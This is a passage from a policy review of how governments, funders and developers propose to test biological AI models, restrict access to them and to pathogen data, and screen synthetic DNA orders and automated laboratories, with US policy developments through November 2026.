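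The ESM3 team compared two versions of its model, one of which was trained without sequences resembling potentially worrying viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but its performance on other proteins did not fall unduly. The test therefore measured both a potentially dangerous ability and the effect of a safeguard. The Center recommended a similar test for all models that can generate biological sequences or structures, since ProteinGym already held 217 suitable datasets.

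These tests are practical because other scientists have already done the laboratory work. But predicting a mutation's effect is a long way from making a working virus, and a model that succeeds with a harmless microbe might fail with a dangerous one. Pannu and colleagues acknowledged that scientists still need laboratory experiments to learn whether a new design works. Proxy tests are probably more useful for identifying models that need a closer look than for proving that a particular model is dangerous.

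Evaluators often test chatbots by comparing how well one group of people does with the chatbot and another does with only the internet. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought this was a poor way to test a biological model on its own, because the main worry is that the model will enable new kinds of harm, not make existing information easier to find. But it wanted to know how much a chatbot could help someone use a biological tool. Microsoft had already found that GPT-4 could give step-by-step instructions for a protein design program.

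The Center also wanted evaluators to keep the details of their results private, because a published account of a successful test could guide attackers. Some outside experts would have secure access to them so they could criticize the methods.

### Who would run the tests

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security listed three reasons to examine a biological model more closely: its developers claim that it has a capability of concern, they trained it on highly sensitive data, or they used more than 10²³ operations to train it. Developers could avoid the first criterion by making no such claim, as they could with Crook's checklists. The other two criteria would still catch some of their models, but only if someone can check the training data and computing power. The Center asked the AI Safety Institute to develop tools for detecting sensitive data in a model's training set.

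Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of biological models were already publicly available, and many of their developers had little money for testing. The Center did not expect the government to evaluate them all, so it proposed that outside firms or other organizations do much of the testing. The AI Safety Institute would publish guidance on choosing an evaluator, and federal grants could include money reserved for testing.

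It also proposed a review before development begins, modeled on the dual-use system. An institutional review entity with experts in both biosecurity and AI would assess the model's likely capabilities, and the developers would write a plan for reducing the risks, which the entity and the funding agency would review. In 2023, the Center's leaders had said that bringing computational work into this system was premature. By the end of 2024, the Center saw early review as a way to avoid wasting money on a model that nobody should release, and as a possible alternative where testing every model was impractical.

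In December 2023, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a more centralized approach. They called for a joint program on biological capability evaluations at the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security in their contribution to the Federation of American Scientists' collection.

Moulange and Rose blamed the lack of tests for biological tools partly on governments, which had concentrated on language models, and partly on universities and companies, which had made little progress. Agencies and developers also struggled to say which capabilities were most worrying, which tools had them, and how the risks might change as people combined tools. The executive order had given the government 270 days to develop new evaluations, which Moulange and Rose thought would be extremely difficult without a dedicated program.

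The Department of Energy would contribute its national laboratories' expertise, and Homeland Security its knowledge of threats. NIST would write standards for the tests, and the Department of Health and Human Services would help reach researchers. The program would cost $2 million to set up and $2 million a year until 2030. A separate testing environment, or "sandbox", at the Department of Energy would cost another $10 million a year.

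Moulange and Rose wanted the government to control the program, with universities and companies as partners, because using outside evaluators would make it harder to guarantee that dangerous test results stayed secret. The Center's plan could cover more models, but more people would handle sensitive information. The two approaches could be combined if government laboratories developed the tests and ran the most sensitive ones, while outside evaluators did the routine checks.

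Moulange and Rose also argued that testing should come before regulation, because without evaluations the government could not know which tools its rules should cover. Testing first would largely address Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, but developers could keep releasing untested models while officials learned how to test them.

### What the Center asked of different audiences

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the requirement to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations. His administration then asked for comments on an AI Action Plan intended to strengthen American dominance in AI.

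In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) argued for testing on national security and business grounds. They said it would help stop foreign adversaries from using American AI to make biological weapons and make the public more willing to trust AI companies. They agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation. They asked the administration to have the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" develop evaluations and standards, wording that would still apply if the institute ceased to exist.

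The table compares this request with the earlier ones.

| Document | Models covered | Who tests | What leads to safeguards or limits | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pannu and colleagues, reply to NIST, February 2024 | Language models and biological design tools | Companies and government agencies, using NIST guidance | Better access to information or methods for making pandemic pathogens | No |
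| Hopkins and colleagues, joint response to the Commission, April 2024 | Highly capable models and those with significant dual-use risks | Developers, with audits by a federal agency | A pandemic-level risk | Yes |
| *AI and biosecurity*, August 2024 | Biological models that used very large amounts of computing power or especially sensitive data | Independent evaluators, under a federal agency | A result above a threshold set in advance | Yes |
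| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reply to the AI Safety Institute, December 2024 | Biological models that meet any of three criteria | Developers, government or outside evaluators | A capability of concern, weighed against the model's benefits | Not through the institute, though regulators or funders could require it |
| Hopkins and colleagues, AI Action Plan submission, March 2025 | Highly capable AI models, including biological ones | Mainly outside evaluators, whom the institute could certify | Risk levels set out in government guidance | No, though standards might lead to requirements |

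Some of these differences reflect what each audience could do. Asking NIST for a new law would have made little sense, and the two proposals for mandatory testing went to a commission that advises Congress and to the readers of a scientific journal. But the White House could have proposed legislation in 2025, and the Center did not ask it to make testing mandatory. In 2024 the Center wrote mostly about pandemics, while its 2025 submission gives more prominence to biological weapons and a "global mass-casualty event". Its core request for government-backed tests of a few very dangerous capabilities stayed the same.

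The business argument relied on a comparison with companies that make synthetic DNA. Hopkins and colleagues noted that the American firms leading on safety were also market leaders. This suggests that a company can screen its orders and still do well, but it does not show that screening made those companies successful. The argument is much weaker for academic developers, who usually give their models away and have no customers to reassure. Voluntary standards would probably need support from funders or journals to influence these developers much.

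As in its brief to Congress, the Center wanted dual-use oversight to cover in silico research and the private sector, but here it asked only for guidance on best practices.

By the time Pannu testified to Congress later in 2025, the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Pannu wanted it to develop assessments for use before models are developed and again before they are released, the same two stages that the Johns Hopkins Center had proposed in December 2024. Pannu was still asking the government to create evaluations more than a year after the Johns Hopkins Center first asked NIST for them.

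## Limiting access to biological AI tools and training data

Some abilities of AI models, such as predicting how a virus could escape the immune system, are both useful and dangerous. Removing that ability would ruin a model for vaccine work, but developers can keep it and control who uses the model.

Checking users also avoids some of the difficulty of checking designs. Screening software can spot a design that resembles a known pathogen, but nobody can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar design would be harmful, as Feldman, Feldman and Anton point out in *Know Your Scientist* (2026). Confirming that someone works at a vaccine laboratory is much easier.

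Under an approach called managed access, developers let only vetted users reach a tool or dataset, with stricter checks for riskier ones. NTI developed the idea for biological tools in three papers over a little more than two years.

### From an open question to a framework

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023). Many considered control over access fundamental, because anyone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards. The companies behind the largest language models already kept them on their own computers and let users send requests through an application programming interface (API). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recommended the same arrangement for many types of AI model.

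The paper was more tentative about biological tools. It listed access controls as a subject for research, including which tools needed them, how to verify users, and how much useful work the limits would prevent. One expert pointed out that running an API takes infrastructure that many academic developers may not have.

The experts were more skeptical about restricting data. They disagreed about which data to restrict, and much of the data was already online in several places. Pathogens account for a disproportionate share of the DNA and protein records in public databases, so removing those records could weaken tools for ordinary protein design.

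*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) examined safeguards that developers could build into the tools, such as software that screens each design and withholds dangerous ones. A user of an open-source tool might disable this software by deleting a few lines of code. Most of the other safeguards therefore depended on first controlling access to the tools.

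The 2024 paper also described a range of options between fully open and fully closed access. For example, a developer can let people run a program without seeing its code, or offer an API that lets them train the model further on their own data. Many users need only a tool's outputs, and only a handful of developers need its code and weights. Carter and colleagues called for several pilot projects, including a shared web platform for protein design tools and two written frameworks, one for access to tools and one for access to data that scientists had yet to generate.

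Carter and Butchello published a framework for managing access to biological AI tools in January 2026. They began with six case studies of organizations that had tried managed access or were considering it. Many of these organizations had judged the risks of their own tools case by case, with little guidance.

### How the framework for tools works

A developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 to 4. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help assess what the tool can do and how likely an attacker would be to use it successfully. Many developers have no access to such experts, so Carter and Butchello offer a simpler method. The developer finds the tool's type in a list of eight, each with examples of possible misuse, and considers how much the tool could help with any of those misuses. For tools that predict a pathogen's properties, one example is identifying features that would make the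 pathogen resistant to drugs.

Three things can raise the level:

- The developers used new experimental data that is not public.
- The tool can produce designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have shown that they work.
- The tool works across a wide range of organisms.

The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently.

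The developer then chooses whether to release the full model or offer it through an API. Using an API lowers the required checks by one level because the developer keeps control of the model and can see how people use it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
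| 2 (low) | General model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

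A person counts as an identifiable, legitimate user if they have a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. If access also requires a reason for using the tool, the developer checks the user's identity more carefully, perhaps by video call, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If access requires a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

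Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those used by DNA companies. Those companies check more closely when an order resembles a pathogen, and often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The checks for AI tools are lighter because a tool produces only information.

The security required after approval also depends on the level. An ordinary open-source license is enough at level 1. At level 2, the license should let users share the tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing. A developer could also keep the weights in a protected computing environment that prevents users from downloading them. This is safer than relying on a license, which may deter leaks but cannot undo them.

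With an API, the developer can watch for unusual numbers of requests, flag designs related to high-risk pathogens and require further checks for heavy users. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

### A vaccine model under the framework

Level 3 would be a reasonable rating for the university group's model, which predicts how viruses might change, if the group trained it only on published sequences. The model has an ability that an attacker would want, but anyone with enough skill could get the same data. If the group then measured how hundreds of mutations in a dangerous virus affect its ability to escape antibodies, and trained the model on the results, the model would closely match the framework's example for level 4.

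A virologist at a public health laboratory in Ghana wants to know whether current vaccines will work against a new variant. The virologist needs only predictions, so API access to the model is enough. Someone from the group video-calls the virologist, looks at the laboratory's website and asks about the work. A computational biologist in another country wants to adapt the model to a different virus and needs the weights. The group asks for the grant documents, speaks to a colleague and has the biologist sign a license that forbids sharing.

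Six months later, the virologist's account begins requesting thousands of predictions about an unrelated virus. The virologist may have a new project, or someone may have stolen the password, so the group can pause the account and ask. The group will probably never know if the biologist does the same with the downloaded copy.

The framework works reasonably well here, but it gives the scientists a lot to do. They have to interview strangers, read grant documents and keep a server running for years, probably beyond the end of the grant that paid for the model.

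### What funders, developers and governments would do

Carter and Butchello want funders to meet much of this cost by offering free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and by paying for new platforms that host many tools and check users on the developers' behalf. Funders would also pay for standard licenses and guides to rating risk, since several of the organizations in the case studies had spent time and paid legal fees to write their own agreements.

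Developers would consider a tool's risk level while designing it, so that they can budget for an API if they need one. They would then apply the controls that match that risk level and share what they learn. Platforms would apply clear and consistent rules about who qualifies for access.

The framework gives governments a very small role. At the end, it recommends that governments, funders and others create incentives for wider adoption once better practices and platforms exist. Until then, a developer could rate a dangerous tool at level 1 and release it, and no one would be responsible for objecting. A law would be premature while experts still disagree about how to assign the levels, but a funder could already require grant recipients to have someone else check their ratings.

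### Making institutions vouch for users

Under NTI's framework, the developer or platform decides whether to trust each user. Feldman and colleagues would give most of that job to the user's employer. They borrow from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

A researcher would apply through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm the person's identity and vouch for the planned use. The organization hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust and apply stricter standards for riskier tools. It would refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them.

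The host would then screen the tool's outputs and monitor each user's behavior over time. If a user generated sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would compare them with the user's stated purpose. The sequences would fit work on influenza vaccines, but the reviewer would investigate further if the user had claimed to study mitochondria. The journal version of the proposal, *Know your scientist*, describes identity checks as a supplement to this screening, which is necessary but insufficient by itself.

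This plan has stronger penalties than NTI's. Hosts would share a list of users and institutions that had lost access for misuse, so an offender could not simply move to another platform. A university that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its researchers, which would give it a reason to check them properly.

The same penalties make mistakes more harmful, because an error on a shared list could shut a scientist out of most of the field's tools. Feldman and colleagues require a person to review each case before a host suspends anyone, but they leave appeals to the individual hosts. A shared list would also need a common appeals process.

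Feldman and colleagues also expect little extra work for researchers, who already seek approval for grants and laboratory protocols. That may be true, but someone at the university has to do the checking, and the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues suggests that many of the offices likely to get this job are already short of money and staff. NTI's shared platforms would avoid this problem by checking users centrally, although platform operators would know less about a scientist than an employer does.

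A malicious scientist with a real job and a plausible project could pass either set of checks. Feldman and colleagues admit that monitoring might miss slow, careful misuse and that a government could set up a front institution. They expect their system to work best against people acting alone.

### Controlling sensitive data

Developers will struggle to build some dangerous tools without the right data. In its brief to Congress on AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks for a process to decide which US datasets, if any, should be available only through managed access. It expects the Department of Commerce and the agencies that fund research to have key roles.

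Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed version of such a process in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Several of them work at Johns Hopkins, and another, Oliver Crook, had proposed the checklists for university committees. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

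| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross into people, infect different hosts, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
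| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use | Secure research environments, decoy data |
| 4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The controls for level 3, plus facial recognition |

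The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. The genome sequence of an influenza virus would be at level 1, while laboratory measurements showing which mutations make influenza spread more easily than known strains would be at level 4. Bloomfield and colleagues put the laboratory data higher because they think it is very hard to work out how a virus behaves from its genome alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if models turned out not to need the laboratory data.

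At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in secure research environments like those that hold medical records. In England, for example, researchers using the OpenSAFELY system send their code to the patient data and never download the records. An environment for pathogen data would check all results before releasing them, and would not let researchers take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Some of the other measures are far from ready. Watermarks often do not survive editing or laboratory work, and software that recognizes people by how they type needs months of data on each user.

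#### Who would set the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. An institutional or regional committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the more worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

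The rules would apply to everyone, including companies with no federal grants. If Congress acted too slowly, the National Institutes of Health or a similar agency could write a first version for the researchers it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues do not want the agency to run the system permanently, because they doubt that a funder, or the scientists it funds, can judge the risks objectively enough.

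They also consider the older dual-use rules too vague because the rules ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, a committee would face much the same uncertainty as a dual-use committee does now.

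The proposal covers only newly created data, so nobody would have to remove pathogen genomes from public databases. This answers much of the skepticism NTI heard in 2023. The proposal also addresses a weakness in NTI's framework for tools, which lets any identifiable, legitimate user download a general model at level 2. That user could then train the model further on viral data, as researchers have already done with the genome model Evo 2. This would be harder without good data on human viruses, so open release would be less risky.

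Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, however, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering safety. The framework's five levels have not had the same support.

### The case for open science

Open release helps scientists check and build on each other's work, and it keeps a tool available after its makers run out of money or move to other jobs. Carter and colleagues report that when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code in 2024, scientists objected so strongly that Google DeepMind promised to release the code and weights.

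Restricting a tool can also hurt its developers' careers. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that kept a detailed epidemic model closed and found that very few journals would publish the results. In the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees praises NTI's framework but doubts that it will catch on in academic laboratories. Persuading these committees to value open-source software took years, and most would not give similar credit for a tool with restricted access.

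NTI mainly replies that most tools would face few or no restrictions. Carter and Butchello would count peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible, even at level 4. They also argue that an open model may not be very accessible, since users need computing power and technical skill to run it. A biologist who cannot program may find a well-designed website more useful than the model's code.

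This is a good reply for people who want to use a tool, but less so for those who want to modify it. Scientists often discover what a model is good for by changing it in ways its makers did not expect, and they may not be able to describe a specific project in advance. The career problem also remains, although a hosted tool at least keeps a record of its users that an academic could show to a promotion committee.

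Managed access can sometimes increase data sharing. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for EBRC, proposes it partly because much US biological data sits in separate, incompatible systems, which holds back research and competitiveness. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* also presents secure, tiered sharing as a way to give more researchers access. A company that would never post its data online might let approved scientists use it in a secure environment. This argument does not apply to virus data that scientists would otherwise have published freely.

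#### Data in an outbreak

Restricting virus data would do the most harm at the start of a pandemic. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting expert panels lift the restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia blogger, examines how that would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and vaccine companies were using the data well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and even a short delay could have slowed work on vaccines and tests.

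The restrictions could lift automatically when health authorities report a new virus spreading among people, and the panel could restore them later. Some sensitive data would become public during false alarms, but that is probably better than delaying vaccine research in a real emergency.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The national laboratories in Carter and Butchello's case studies were confident they could host large models and vet their users. Smaller organizations worried about legal fees, computing bills and staff time. A simple registration form might be manageable, but even that is hard to maintain in a laboratory where students and researchers leave every few years.

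Shared platforms are the best way to limit access, because one team can check users for hundreds of tools. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want Congress to pay for a secure environment where small laboratories could use restricted data, with fees covering some of the running costs. These platforms would be expensive, and academic funders rarely pay for such infrastructure. Without shared platforms, small laboratories would probably release their tools openly or stop sharing them.

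The usual signs of legitimacy, such as a well-known employer or a long list of publications, put scientists in poorer countries at a disadvantage because they favor people at rich, established institutions. NTI's interviewees recommended flexible rules, free or cheap access, and having a person review each application. These measures would help these scientists, but they cost more than automated checks, and flexible rules are easier for an impostor to exploit.

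Some scientists may not want to apply. Researchers abroad might not trust a platform run by a US government laboratory, though one run by an international research organization might ease that worry. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development around the world, has already committed to building a platform for its own tools. Some scientists might also hesitate to identify themselves, one of NTI's interviewees said, in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

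### Tools already released

These proposals cannot restrict models that people have already downloaded, and Feldman and colleagues say their system does not work for open-source tools. They suggest that the government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable new tools on hosted platforms. Even then, other developers may soon release an open alternative, as happened with AlphaFold 3.

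*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for concentrating oversight on the embargo period before a model becomes widely available. Evaluators would use that time to assess what the model can do now and what it might do if trained on more data. This would not help with older tools, but the most worrying abilities are still emerging, so many of the models that most need controls probably do not exist yet.

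The harder a tool is to copy, the longer a restriction delays others from getting the same capability. If a model was trained on public data, another group with enough computing power can build a similar one, but if it depends on years of unpublished laboratory work with a dangerous virus, a competitor has to repeat the experiments or steal the results. Managed access is therefore much more useful for models built on new, restricted data than for those that others could rebuild from a public database.

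## Screening DNA orders and automated laboratories

Access controls do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But a virus designed on a computer still has to be made, and laboratories often order custom DNA from a company. If the company screens the order, it matters much less who trained the model, whether anyone tested it, or how its developers released it.

The idea of screening DNA orders is older than the worry about AI. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that they could produce working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. Four years later, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and said federal funding should depend on using companies that met them. The government did not write a funding rule until 2024, a delay traced in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and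 Sharkey, 2026).

### Helena's six recommendations

By then Helena had made DNA screening a priority for governments worried about AI. Many of the experts its staff consulted had pointed to weak oversight of how people design and manufacture genetic material, and the group that met in Bellagio tested possible responses. The 2023 chairperson's statement that came out of the meeting makes six recommendations:

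- Governments should set up public-private AI task forces at the highest executive level, supported by technical working groups.
- Governments should work with companies to stop digital designs from becoming physical threats, starting with mandatory screening of DNA synthesis.
- The task forces should consider whether and how to control access to powerful AI models, while the working groups develop ways to test them.
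- Governments should strengthen oversight of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens and update their definitions of which pathogens are concerning.
- Research funders should treat biosafety and biosecurity as a core part of their work, with regular reviews and money for safety in project budgets.
- Governments should invest in detecting and responding to outbreaks.

Helena's recommendation on pathogen research would keep the existing review system but give riskier projects more scrutiny. Governments would also create independent review mechanisms. Independent review would be a real change from the 2014 rules, under which a university's own committee judges its colleagues' work. Helena also wanted reviewers to look for safer alternatives to the riskiest experiments, and funders to pay for those alternatives.

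Helena wanted the new task forces' funding and structure to protect them from undue influence, since companies would help run them. The statement asks the task forces only to "consider" controls on access to AI models, such as requiring developers to check their users' identities.

Helena describes the boundary between a digital design and a physical organism as fragile but still the primary safeguard against misuse. It calls mandatory screening of DNA orders the "essential first step" in protecting that boundary. AI might help someone find a harmful biological function and plan how to produce it, but a company that screens orders could still refuse to make the DNA.

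Helena illustrates the danger with a classroom exercise in which a chatbot, in one hour, helped graduate students identify four potential pandemic pathogens and directed them to companies that make DNA. Helena concedes that the instructions could not have enabled an untrained person to engineer a pandemic pathogen, and that the students might have found the same information without AI. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about what chatbots add to existing sources, but it better supports screening, because the students' next step would have been to order DNA.

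In 2023, screening DNA orders was also easier to require than testing AI models, because companies had been checking orders for years, while hardly anyone had tested a biological AI tool for dangerous capabilities.

### How a company checks an order

Suppose a virologist developing a vaccine orders a gene from a highly pathogenic avian influenza virus. The DNA supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen, as it probably would be here, the software flags the order and an expert reviews it.

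The company also checks the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced a protocol in 2009 that requires every customer to give an institution, an address and contact details, and the company to compare the customer's name with government lists. If a customer orders a regulated pathogen's DNA, the company makes further checks, including asking about the DNA's intended use. The expert can then accept the order, ask for more information about the customer, or reject it.

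Federal guidance from 2023 describes warning signs, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job or an unusual method of payment. If the company cannot resolve its concerns, it can contact the FBI. The virologist in this example would probably get the gene after a short delay, because the check is meant to find out who wants a dangerous sequence and why, and vaccine researchers often have a good reason.

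Deciding which sequences are dangerous is difficult. Epstein and colleagues write that the 2010 federal guidance relied on lists of pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. The 2023 guidance added sequences from unregulated organisms if they contribute to disease or toxicity. Many experts welcomed the wider scope, but several found the new definition ambiguous. Pannu and colleagues faced the same choice between lists and functions when deciding what to test AI models for.

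NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some new AI-designed sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service. A DNA company needs some way to recognize that a design is dangerous, even if it doesn't know which model produced it. Screening therefore works best alongside research on what unfamiliar sequences do.

Expert review is also expensive, and its share of a company's costs has grown as DNA has become cheaper. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics considered this less thorough, and the companies withdrew the plan within months. Free software has since lowered the cost somewhat. One system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database in encrypted form, which keeps customers' designs confidential and prevents anyone from using the database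 as a catalog of dangerous sequences.

Many DNA providers may still not screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without publicizing it, so the true share is probably higher.

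### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA. Scientists don't have to wait for a delivery, but no outside company sees what they make. When the government revised its guidance in October 2023, it noted in the Federal Register (2023) that these machines were increasingly common.

The guidance asked manufacturers to sell machines that could make dangerous sequences only to verified customers, and encouraged them to build screening software and record-keeping into the equipment. Commenters on the draft pointed out that laboratories keep equipment for years and may pass it on, so a manufacturer would have to keep track of each machine long after the sale.

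Helena had already asked its proposed working groups to consider individuals who operate benchtop machines, as well as companies and publicly funded scientists. Overseeing those individuals would require controls on the machines themselves, since someone with no employer or federal grant has no institution to supervise the work.

### Screening experiments as well as DNA

Automated laboratories can also turn digital designs into physical organisms. Some, called cloud laboratories, let customers send instructions over the internet for robots to carry out. Others use AI to choose the next experiment and need little or no human involvement.

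In the Federation of American Scientists' December 2023 collection, Tessa Alexanian proposed that the government write screening guidance for automated laboratories. Alexanian worried that remote access could let people use equipment they would struggle to buy or program themselves, and that an unsupervised system could accidentally make something dangerous. Laboratory operators would therefore screen both the user and the experiment.

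Checking an automated laboratory's users would be much like checking a DNA company's customers, but checking their experiments would probably be harder. Software can compare a DNA sequence with a database, but the danger of a laboratory procedure depends on the organism, the order of the steps and what the scientist is trying to achieve. But the laboratory's operator can see far more than a DNA company. It receives the instructions, handles the materials and records the results, so it can stop a project that departs from its description.

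Alexanian wanted to follow the path of DNA screening, which began with voluntary guidance that gave companies time to work out what was practical before screening became a condition of federal funding. This makes sense for a young industry, although the voluntary stage can last a long time, as it did for DNA screening.

At about the same time, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was considering a national network of automated laboratories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and three partner organizations responded in April 2024 that such a network should be built only with biosecurity safeguards. A public network would be a good place to try Alexanian's idea, because the government could set rules for every user without a new law covering private laboratories.

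In 2024, federal policy included cloud laboratories and contract research companies among the DNA providers that had to screen orders. The rules covered the genetic material these laboratories supplied, but not all the experiments they ran. Private funders are now paying more attention to what the rules left out. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) announces a program at the grantmaker Sentinel Bio that will start with automated laboratories, contract research companies and physical materials such as live pathogens. Alexanian joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to lead its separate work on DNA screening.

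### From voluntary guidance to a funding rule

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the first serious attempt to make DNA screening a requirement. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework and required agencies that fund research to make their grantees buy DNA from companies that followed it. NIST was to develop technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security was to test whether screening worked. Helena says its statement influenced the order.

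The White House released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which covered both DNA and RNA, in April 2024 and revised it that September. From April 2025, scientists with federal life-sciences funding were supposed to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that screened orders. Providers would first check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), and the minimum length would drop to 50 in October 2026.

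Verification was weak because a company could qualify by declaring that it followed the framework. Epstein and colleagues report that NIST and Homeland Security had not produced the standards and tests called for in the order before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, leaving the framework's status in doubt.

On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, which also led to the July 2026 research policy. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and strengthen enforcement, but the deadline passed in August 2025 with no replacement. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

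#### The June 2026 letter

The replacement had still not appeared, so supporters of screening turned to Congress. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

An open letter followed on June 3. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize it, published the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signers asked Congress to make screening mandatory for DNA orders and benchtop machines before the end of its session. They also wanted companies to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. They suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing federal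 and industry guidelines.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter. So did Dybul, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI president Christine Wormuth, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI companies' claims. They could agree partly because the letter does not depend on a particular view of AI. It describes the evidence about present biosecurity risks as mixed and argues that screening would be worthwhile anyway.

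The AI executives gave up little by asking for a rule that would mostly bind another industry. The DNA companies' support is more telling because they would have to do the screening. Leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed, and they had a commercial reason to, because companies that pay for careful screening now compete with others that skip it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily, so a badly designed law could protect them from smaller rivals. Free software and public standards would reduce that risk.

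#### The November 2026 policy

The White House finally issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out who has to do what:

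| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, including partners they pass money to | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers |
| Suppliers that want approval | Verify customers, send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, report unresolved concerns and keep records for at least eight years |
| Screeners | Check sequences and report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |
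| NIST | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screeners and suppliers |
| Department of Health and Human Services, with the Department of Agriculture | Publish the list of approved suppliers |

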